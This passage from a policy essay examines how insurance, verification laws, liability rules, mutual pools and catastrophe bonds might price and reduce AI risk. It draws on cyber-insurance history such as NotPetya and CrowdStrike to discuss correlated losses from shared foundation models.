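Some lawmakers prefer to license independent verification organisations, private bodies that would audit AI companies without insuring them. Connecticut passed a law in 2026 creating a voluntary pilot with up to five verifiers, starting in July 2027. A company whose system passes will be able to use the result as evidence in court. A bill in Ohio would go further by presuming that a verified company is not liable for harms in the category the verifier checked. A claimant could overcome that presumption only with clear and convincing evidence of misconduct, misrepresentation or concealment. A Californian bill to shield certified developers from liability failed in 2026.

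Weil, who teaches law at the University of Houston, objects that developers would typically choose and pay their verifiers. He expects developers to shop for lenient ones, as issuers of securities did with credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. He would give the job of verification to insurers, because their own money would be at stake. The government would set the minimum coverage and check that insurers were solvent, and insurers would hire technical experts or pay an outside firm to evaluate the developer.

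Under Weil's proposal, policies would cover a developer's whole operation. A major new training run or a decision to release a model's weights for anyone to download would trigger a new risk assessment. Weil would also require insurers to disclose their risk assessments, hold them liable for false ones, and keep public oversight for the most extreme risks. *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (Dattani, 2026) suggests that a mutual insurer owned by the developers could enforce standards and review incidents.

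CSIS replies that rating agencies had no comparable supervision, whereas verifiers would need a public licence. The Connecticut and Ohio measures also prohibit verifiers' staff from working for or owning shares in the companies they check. These rules would prevent some conflicts of interest, but verifiers would still want developers to hire them again the next year.

So would an insurer. Weil is probably right that an insurer that was too lenient would lose money on claims when losses are frequent. But if a disaster has a 1-in-1,000 chance each year, a lenient insurer could collect premiums for decades before anyone discovered its mistake. CSIS suggests using both verifiers and insurers, with insurers relying on verifiers' reports while keeping their own money at risk.

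### Exclusions and the new AI policies

Many ordinary insurers are preparing to withdraw cover for AI, even as proponents discuss making it compulsory. Most older business policies neither mention nor exclude AI, so they may cover it implicitly, which is known as silent cover. *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply*, by Rosanes, reports an AIUC study that found that more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents may be in conventional policies. AIUC has an interest in persuading companies that they need a separate policy, although the study's co-authors included experts from other insurers and from Anthropic and OpenAI.

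In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced three optional exclusions for generative AI. The broadest removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury "arising out of" generative AI, defined as a trained model that can create content such as text, images or code (Lyons 2026, *Arising Out of AI?*). A company that published a defamatory advertisement written by a chatbot might have no cover for the resulting lawsuit. The insurer W.R. Berkley has proposed excluding claims over "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so a customer could lose its cover merely because a claimant alleged that AI was used.

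More than 60 groups of property and casualty insurers filed for AI exclusions in 2026. By April, state regulators had approved over 80% of such requests from subsidiaries of large insurers, according to The Information, as cited by CSIS. Insurers may not use the exclusions that regulators approve. AIG, for example, has said it has no current plans to use its own. A lawyer interviewed for *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) expected many insurers to adopt the exclusions soon, but said nobody yet knew how broad they would be. Insurers are also narrowing cover separately in cyber, professional, directors' and employment policies. The law firm Fenwick warns that this could leave companies with gaps that no single policy fills.

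CSIS fears that exclusions will slow the adoption of AI, because many companies cannot do business without insurance. The effect on safety is less clear. Without cover there is no moral hazard, but a company also loses any inspections and advice from its insurer, and its victims may go unpaid if it goes bankrupt. Exclusions may also help a specialist market to form, as they did for cyber insurance. The insurance scholars Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey expect such a market to form, and think worries about whether AI can be insured are exaggerated or unwarranted.

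The specialist market is still small. AIUC insures AI agents for up to $50 million per customer. Armilla AI offers up to $25 million against failures such as poor performance, invented facts and breaches of regulations. It sells these policies on behalf of two insurers in the Lloyd's market, which carry the losses. Weil argues that insurers judge risks carefully because their own money is at stake, but in arrangements like this one, that depends partly on how insurers pay the firms that sell their policies. Testudo launched a policy in January 2026 for medium-sized and large companies that face lawsuits over their use of generative AI. It also compiles data on such lawsuits, whose cumulative number in the United States grew by 978% between 2021 and 2025.

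Munich Re, which has insured AI performance since 2018, avoids some of the difficulty by insuring something it can measure. It agrees on a target with the customer, such as a maximum error rate, and pays if the system does worse. It has evaluated and insured a tool for screening mortgages, among other systems. This coverage is closer to a warranty than to liability insurance, since nobody has to sue or prove fault.

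Harbor, which launched in October 2026 with $10 million of funding, combines insurance with constant monitoring. Insurance Journal's *Harbor Emerges From Stealth with $10M Funding to Handle AI-Agent Risk* (2026) gives no policy limits but reports that Harbor finds every agent a company runs and measures each one's risk. It then checks the agents' decisions against the company's rules, blocks those that break them, and measures the risk again whenever an agent's model, tools or data change. Harbor argues that a one-time assessment is of little use because an agent can repeat a mistake thousands of times before anyone notices. Its approach could give an insurer far more information than the questionnaires that cyber insurers have relied on, though only claims data will show whether the blocking prevents losses.

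The new policies could pay for many routine failures. A customer dispute over Air Canada's chatbot, for instance, cost the airline only C$812. But a $50 million policy would have covered only a thirtieth of Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement. In the illustration above, such a policy would add only $25,000 a year to what the developer saves by taking the precaution.

### Who pays when nobody is liable

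Liability insurance gives developers little reason to take care if courts rarely hold them liable. If victims of the imagined disaster had a 10% chance of winning in court, the developer with $2 billion of cover would save $600,000 a year by taking the precaution, instead of $6 million. Contracts can also shift losses away from developers. OpenAI's standard business terms limit its liability to what the customer paid in the previous 12 months, although OpenAI protects customers against some intellectual property claims.

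Trout wants the law to make developers liable for certain catastrophes whether or not they were negligent. He cites the American laws of the 1910s that made employers responsible for workplace injuries. Insurers sent in inspectors and safety engineers, and injury rates fell by half between 1926 and 1945. Machinery and working practices also improved in those years, so insurers were not responsible for the whole decline.

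Trout's preference for a single insurer makes strict liability, under which developers pay regardless of fault, more important. In negligence cases, courts often compare a firm's conduct with normal practice in its industry. Trout points out that an insurer covering every developer could therefore reduce its claims by keeping that standard low, and might avoid research that would raise it. Under strict liability, the insurer would gain more from preventing harm.

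Political support for more liability is growing in the United States. *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) reports that the Trump administration has embraced legal liability as a way to enforce AI safety. A House Democrat has drafted a bill to make it easier to sue developers, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. The European Commission, by contrast, withdrew its proposed AI Liability Directive in 2025.

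Geistfeld (2026), in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, warns that strict liability, which does not require proof of fault, could leave potential victims worse off. Many already have health or other insurance, and if a company's liability policy covers the same injuries, they pay for that cover again through higher prices. If strict liability prevented $10 million of injuries a year but raised the total cost of insurance by $15 million, the public would be safer but $5 million worse off. Geistfeld accepts that negligence may be hard to prove when nobody can explain an AI system's decision, but argues that the gain in safety has to exceed the extra cost of insurance.

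The objection is strongest against a broad mandate, which would cover many routine injuries that victims' own policies already pay for. It is weaker against Trout's narrow mandate, because existing policies exclude many of the catastrophes he has in mind. Health insurance would still overlap with the narrow mandate, and neither side has estimated how much duplicate cover it would create.

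## Can insurers carry losses that strike many customers at once?

An insurer that covers 1,000 houses in different towns can predict fairly well how many will burn down, even though it can't predict which ones. That stops working when losses are correlated, meaning that a shared cause tends to strike many policyholders at once. Cyber insurance brought in only $60 million to $120 million in premiums in 2002, and Böhme (2005) argued in *Cyber-Insurance Revisited* that correlated losses helped explain why the market was so small.

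### How a shared platform raises the premium

Böhme was not convinced by the usual explanations, such as missing data and the frequency of cyber losses. Like Schneier, he pointed out that insurers covered satellites despite having little data, and he added that they would cover even warships in wartime. He argued that computers were different because most of them ran on the same few platforms. Software becomes more useful as more people use compatible systems, outside companies write programs for the leading platform first, and an extra copy costs almost nothing to make. These conditions favour one dominant platform, and a single flaw in it exposes most of an insurer's customers at once.

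An insurer needs enough capital to survive a bad year, and it has to pay for that capital even in good years. In *Should Cyber-Insurance Providers Invest in Software Security?*, Laszka and Grossklags (2015) therefore count expected claims and interest on this safety capital as the insurer's main costs.

In an invented example, an insurer sells 1,000 policies of $10 million, and each customer has a 1% chance a year of losing the full amount. The insurer wants to survive all but the worst year in 200, and capital costs it 8% a year. If losses are independent, it expects ten claims a year, costing $100 million. A 1-in-200 year brings about 19 claims, or $190 million, so the insurer needs $90 million of capital beyond its expected claims. To cover expected claims and the cost of that capital, ignoring administrative costs, it has to charge each customer about $107,000 a year.

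Now suppose that half of each customer's risk comes from a shared software failure, which has a 1-in-100 chance of happening each year and hits half the customers. Expected claims barely change, but a 1-in-200 year now produces about 500 claims and costs $5 billion. The premium rises to nearly $500,000, about four-fifths of it to pay for capital that the insurer will probably never use. The last row of the table shows the result if the insurer caps its total payment for the shared failure at $500 million.

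| | Expected claims | 1-in-200 year | Premium per customer |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Independent losses** | $100 million | $190 million | $107,000 |
| **Shared failure, full cover** | about $100 million | about $5 billion | nearly $500,000 |
| **Shared failure, capped cover** | about $55 million | about $520 million | about $92,000 |

The cap makes the policy affordable again, but in a shared failure each customer would receive only $1 million of its $10 million loss.

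Few customers would pay $500,000 to insure against an average loss of $100,000. Böhme calculated how correlated losses could be before customers stopped buying cover, on a scale from 0 (independent losses) to 1 (everyone suffers a loss or nobody does). In one set of results, moderately cautious customers with a 10% chance of loss would buy cover up to a correlation of 0.37. Those with a 1% chance would stop at 0.04, far below the roughly 0.25 in the illustration. Correlation therefore reduces demand most for cheap policies against unlikely losses, the kind he thought a mature market would need.

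Users of a less common platform could in principle pay less, since their losses would not coincide with everyone else's. But the insurer needs enough of them to make their claims predictable. In an example with a 10% chance of loss, Böhme found that 80 users would be enough if the correlation on the dominant platform was 0.1, but the insurer would need 5,000 if it was 0.01. He admitted that his measure of correlation was unrealistic, and that a platform's popularity probably also affects how often attackers break into it.

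Correlation also matters inside a single firm. *On the Limits of Cyber-Insurance* (Böhme and Kataria, 2006) distinguishes correlation between a firm's own computers from correlation between different firms. A firm has more reason to buy insurance if its computers tend to fail together, because if they fail independently, its yearly losses are fairly steady and it can pay for them itself. Correlation between firms raises the premium an insurer has to charge. Cybersecurity Wiki's *Models and Measures for Correlation in Cyber-Insurance*, which summarises their companion paper, gives insider attacks as an example of high correlation within a firm but low correlation across firms. A dishonest administrator can disable all of an employer's systems without affecting other firms, which makes the risk suitable for insurance. Worms such as Blaster and Sasser, which exploited flaws in Windows and infected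 millions of computers, are much harder to insure because they strike many firms at once.

### NotPetya and CrowdStrike

The market grew despite these problems, and American cyber premiums reached $7.46 billion in 2025. Two large incidents help show whether insurers had learned to price correlated losses or had mostly avoided covering them.

In 2017 the NotPetya attack spread from Ukrainian accounting software to shipping companies, drug makers, hospitals and food processors around the world. *Cyber Insurance and Systemic Market Risk* puts the total damage at up to $10 billion. According to Trout, insurers paid about $3 billion of that. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike distributed a faulty update that crashed Windows computers worldwide, with no attacker involved. Trout puts the insured losses at $400 million to $1.5 billion. The insurer Parametrix estimated that the outage cost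 Fortune 500 companies, excluding Microsoft, $5.4 billion in direct losses.

CrowdStrike sells the kind of monitoring software that many cyber insurers now require. Such a requirement can make each customer safer, but if many customers meet it by buying the same product, their losses can also become more correlated.

Trout reads both events as evidence that insurers priced catastrophic cyber risk fairly well overall. Cyber insurers had a low loss ratio in 2017, premiums stayed stable until 2019, and early reports showed no large increase after CrowdStrike. Among the insurers that wrote the largest and most complex policies, only about 5% paid out more than they earned in premiums between 2015 and 2017.

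But most of the NotPetya losses cannot have fallen on American cyber policies. Even in 2019, premiums for these policies were only $2.25 billion. At the 2017 loss ratio of 32.4%, claims would have been about $730 million. The rest of the $3 billion must have fallen on other kinds of policy or on insurers abroad. The drug maker Merck alone claimed $1.4 billion under property policies. This was silent cover, so the low loss ratio in cyber insurance is little evidence of whether insurers had priced it.

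Merck's insurers refused to pay, citing an exclusion for acts of war, because Western governments blamed the NotPetya attack on the Russian military. New Jersey courts ruled in 2021, and again on appeal in 2023, that the exclusion did not apply to this kind of attack, and the remaining insurers settled in January 2024. By then the industry had rewritten its policies. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes how Lloyd's of London required property insurers to say whether they covered cyber losses. From 2023, Lloyd's also required cyber policies to exclude the most severe state-backed attacks. A similar attack might therefore cost insurers less simply because more of its victims would have no cover.

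The sceptics' reading fits these facts better, although the two readings are compatible. Insurers priced the losses they agreed to carry, and used exclusions and limits to avoid many others. No true catastrophe has tested them yet. Trout cites a 2023 estimate that a 1-in-250-year event would cost insurers $30 billion in the United States, about four times that year's cyber premiums. The market is less than 30 years old, so it would probably look healthy even if insurers had badly underpriced such an event.

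A single event can suddenly change what insurers charge for a risk, as happened with terrorism. Before the attacks of September 11, 2001, American insurers usually included terrorism cover in commercial policies at no extra charge. The attacks cost them $32.5 billion, and the price of each dollar of cover for Chicago's O'Hare Airport then rose more than 275-fold. Trout concludes that insurers cope well with recognised risks they cannot yet measure, but badly with risks they have not thought of.

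### When many firms use the same AI model

Thousands of companies build products on a few foundation models, general-purpose AI models made by companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. A faulty update to one model could make thousands of customer-service or accounting tools fail in the same way on the same day. Insurers have recognised this risk and, according to Trout, should therefore be able to manage it.

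Insurers do not yet seem to be offering to cover AI losses that strike many customers at once. Leung and colleagues compared 55 AI threats with 26 insurance products, endorsements and exclusions. None of the products publicly offered to cover the combined losses that many firms would suffer from a model provider's failure. The study relied largely on public descriptions rather than signed contracts, so it does not establish what insurers would pay. Individual policies might still cover individual firms' claims from such a failure.

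Leung and colleagues think this risk is harder to handle than a hurricane. Insurers can use a hurricane's name, date and wind speed to decide when reinsurance (the insurance they buy for themselves) should pay. But a model can start making mistakes without any outside event, and there is no agreed scale for how serious the failure is. Leung and colleagues expect insurers to respond with exclusions for provider failures and lower limits on the total they pay for any one failure, as happened in cyber insurance. Insurers could then remain profitable, as in the last row of the table, while their customers carried most of a shared loss.

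The usual conditions of cover would do little to prevent such a failure. As Laszka and Grossklags point out, insurers reward precautions inside each firm, which mainly reduce the independent losses that insurers can already carry. They proposed that insurers instead spend money on the shared software, for example by paying people who find flaws in it. In their model this can be profitable for a monopoly insurer, though competing insurers would again be tempted to leave the cost to their rivals.

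An AI insurer could likewise pay for tests of a widely used model, though it would need the developer's cooperation. It could also offer discounts to customers who can switch to a second provider. Switching would help less if both models had the same weakness, which is plausible when developers use similar data and training methods.

### A disaster larger than any insurer

A single developer could also cause a disaster that exceeds any insurer's capital. Because only one customer would claim, the insurer can protect itself completely with a policy limit, but the victims bear any losses above that limit. American property and casualty insurers had a combined surplus of about $1.1 trillion in 2023, according to Trout, but that money also has to support their policies on houses, cars and everything else.

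Developers can already buy cover for professional errors, bodily injury, property damage and cyber incidents. Trout expects these policies to pay for most of the AI failures seen so far, unless insurers add AI exclusions. He thinks the policies almost certainly exclude war-like acts, nuclear harm and failures of critical infrastructure. Special catastrophe cover might add as much as about $500 million, far below the roughly $20 billion that he considers the most cover any company can buy.

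Anthropic's filing to sell shares to the public in October 2026 is consistent with this. It warns that the company's policies "may not provide sufficient coverage" for the harm AI incidents could cause (Zeballos-Roig, 2026, *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*). The losses could be beyond insurers' expertise as well as their capacity, according to *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (EconoTimes, 2026). Companies have legal reasons to list every conceivable risk in these filings, so the warning is not evidence that a catastrophe is likely. But *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026) notes that insurance did not fully pay for the company's $1.5 billion copyright settlement, a loss far smaller than the catastrophes in question. The filing also discloses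 uncapped indemnities, which are promises to cover other parties' losses without limit. Depending on their terms, these could bring many customers' losses from one failure back to the developer.

The dispute over cyber insurers' record matters less for disasters that strike many customers at once. Even if Trout is right that insurers can price the first $500 million or $20 billion of a loss, pricing that part accurately would not cover the rest of the loss or give insurers a reason to prevent it.

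### Mutuals, pools and the nuclear precedent

In a mutual, developers would pay for one another's accidents. If five of them contributed $400 million each, they could fund the $2 billion that Trout proposes as a minimum. He prefers this arrangement because the members understand the technology, could lend the mutual their engineers and would have reason to police one another. But the members' fortunes are also correlated. A disaster serious enough to exhaust the mutual might lead governments to shut down similar models or investors to abandon the industry, just when the mutual needed more money.

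In a compulsory pool, ordinary insurers would pay the claims instead, and a loss of a few billion dollars would be small for each of them. Trout expects a pool to charge more than a mutual and do less to prevent accidents, but still do more to prevent them than competing insurers would.

The American nuclear industry combines an insurance pool with other sources of money. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, operators must carry liability insurance, which now pays up to about $500 million for each site. If an accident costs more, the operators of all the country's large reactors share the next layer of roughly $16 billion. Beyond that, Congress would have to decide how to pay. The shared layer gives each operator a stake in the others' safety. Raising $16 billion from five AI developers would cost each more than $3 billion.

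Trout cites a 1981 study of nuclear insurers' premiums, which put their estimate at one serious accident in about 400 reactor-years. That estimate proved far more accurate than the official one. Some of the accuracy may have come from caution, since insurers charge more when they are unsure. The estimate also covers only how often reactors are damaged, not how much harm the public suffers, and policy limits protected the insurers from the largest losses. They have not substantially raised their maximum cover, adjusted for inflation, since 1957.

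Insurers would also have far less experience to learn from with AI than with nuclear power. A hundred reactors produce 400 reactor-years of experience in four years, while five AI developers would need 80 years to produce 400 developer-years.

A government backstop, a public promise to pay losses above what private insurers can carry, could provide far more money than any of these arrangements. Taxpayers would bear the cost, and Leung and colleagues rate the backstop as the remedy with the most moral hazard. Developers would therefore have to keep paying a substantial share of losses themselves. Trout suggests that the government could also charge them risk-based premiums and spend the money on safety. These premiums would preserve some incentive to prevent losses, but officials would have to estimate the same probabilities that private insurers struggle to estimate.

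### Bonds and punitive damages

Catastrophe bonds cover losses with money from investors instead of insurers. *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (Reti and Weil, AI Frontiers, 2026) proposes that investors place money in a separate fund and that each developer pay them a yearly fee. If a defined disaster happens, the fund pays for the damage and the investors lose some or all of their money. Because the money is already in the fund, the payout doesn't depend on an insurer staying solvent.

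Reti and Weil assume that investors would expect to lose 2% of their money a year and would demand a return of 10% to 14%. At that return, if five developers paid $10 million each, the fund could hold $350 million to $500 million. Reti and Weil think the market could grow to $3 billion to $5 billion within years if governments required participation or investors gained confidence.

The fee would depend partly on an independent index of each developer's safety. At the proposed prices, a developer with $100 million of cover could save at most about $4 million a year by moving from the highest fee to the lowest. That is a weak incentive for a company that spends hundreds of millions on safety. The index would also need reliable safety measurements, and investors have no historical losses to check it against.

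The bond also needs a clear rule for when to pay. Waiting for a court to award damages would be accurate but slow. Paying after a measurable event, such as an AI system gaining access to a certain amount of resources, would be quicker, but the event might cause little harm or might not occur in a real disaster. A rule based on total losses across the industry would avoid arguments about which developer was responsible, but would weaken each developer's incentive to be careful. Investors also worry that an AI disaster would probably reduce the value of their technology shares. Hurricanes rarely do that, which is one reason investors like ordinary catastrophe bonds.

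Weil also proposes that courts award punitive damages, meaning damages beyond the victim's actual loss, when a smaller accident reveals a risk too large to insure. A developer with a 1-in-10,000 chance each year of causing a $1 trillion disaster creates an expected loss of $100 million a year. If related but smaller accidents happen once every ten years on average, a court could add $1 billion to the damages for each. The developer would then save an average of $50 million a year by making those accidents half as common.

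The developer would pay, up to the value of its assets and any insurance that covered such damages. This would give it a much larger incentive than the bonds, and the incentive would apply before the disaster happens. But the approach would work only if smaller accidents give warning of larger ones, and judges or juries would have to estimate the probability of something that has never occurred. American courts also generally reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct, so Weil's proposal would require a change in the law.

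No payment can compensate for human extinction, because nobody would be left to receive it. Anthropic tells investors in its S-1 filing that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon*). Insurance could reduce the risk of extinction only by changing what developers do beforehand, either because precautions against smaller disasters also help or because developers have to pay in advance for the danger they create. Weil's damages and Trout's government premiums could both impose such a charge, but its size would depend on a probability that past claims can't confirm.
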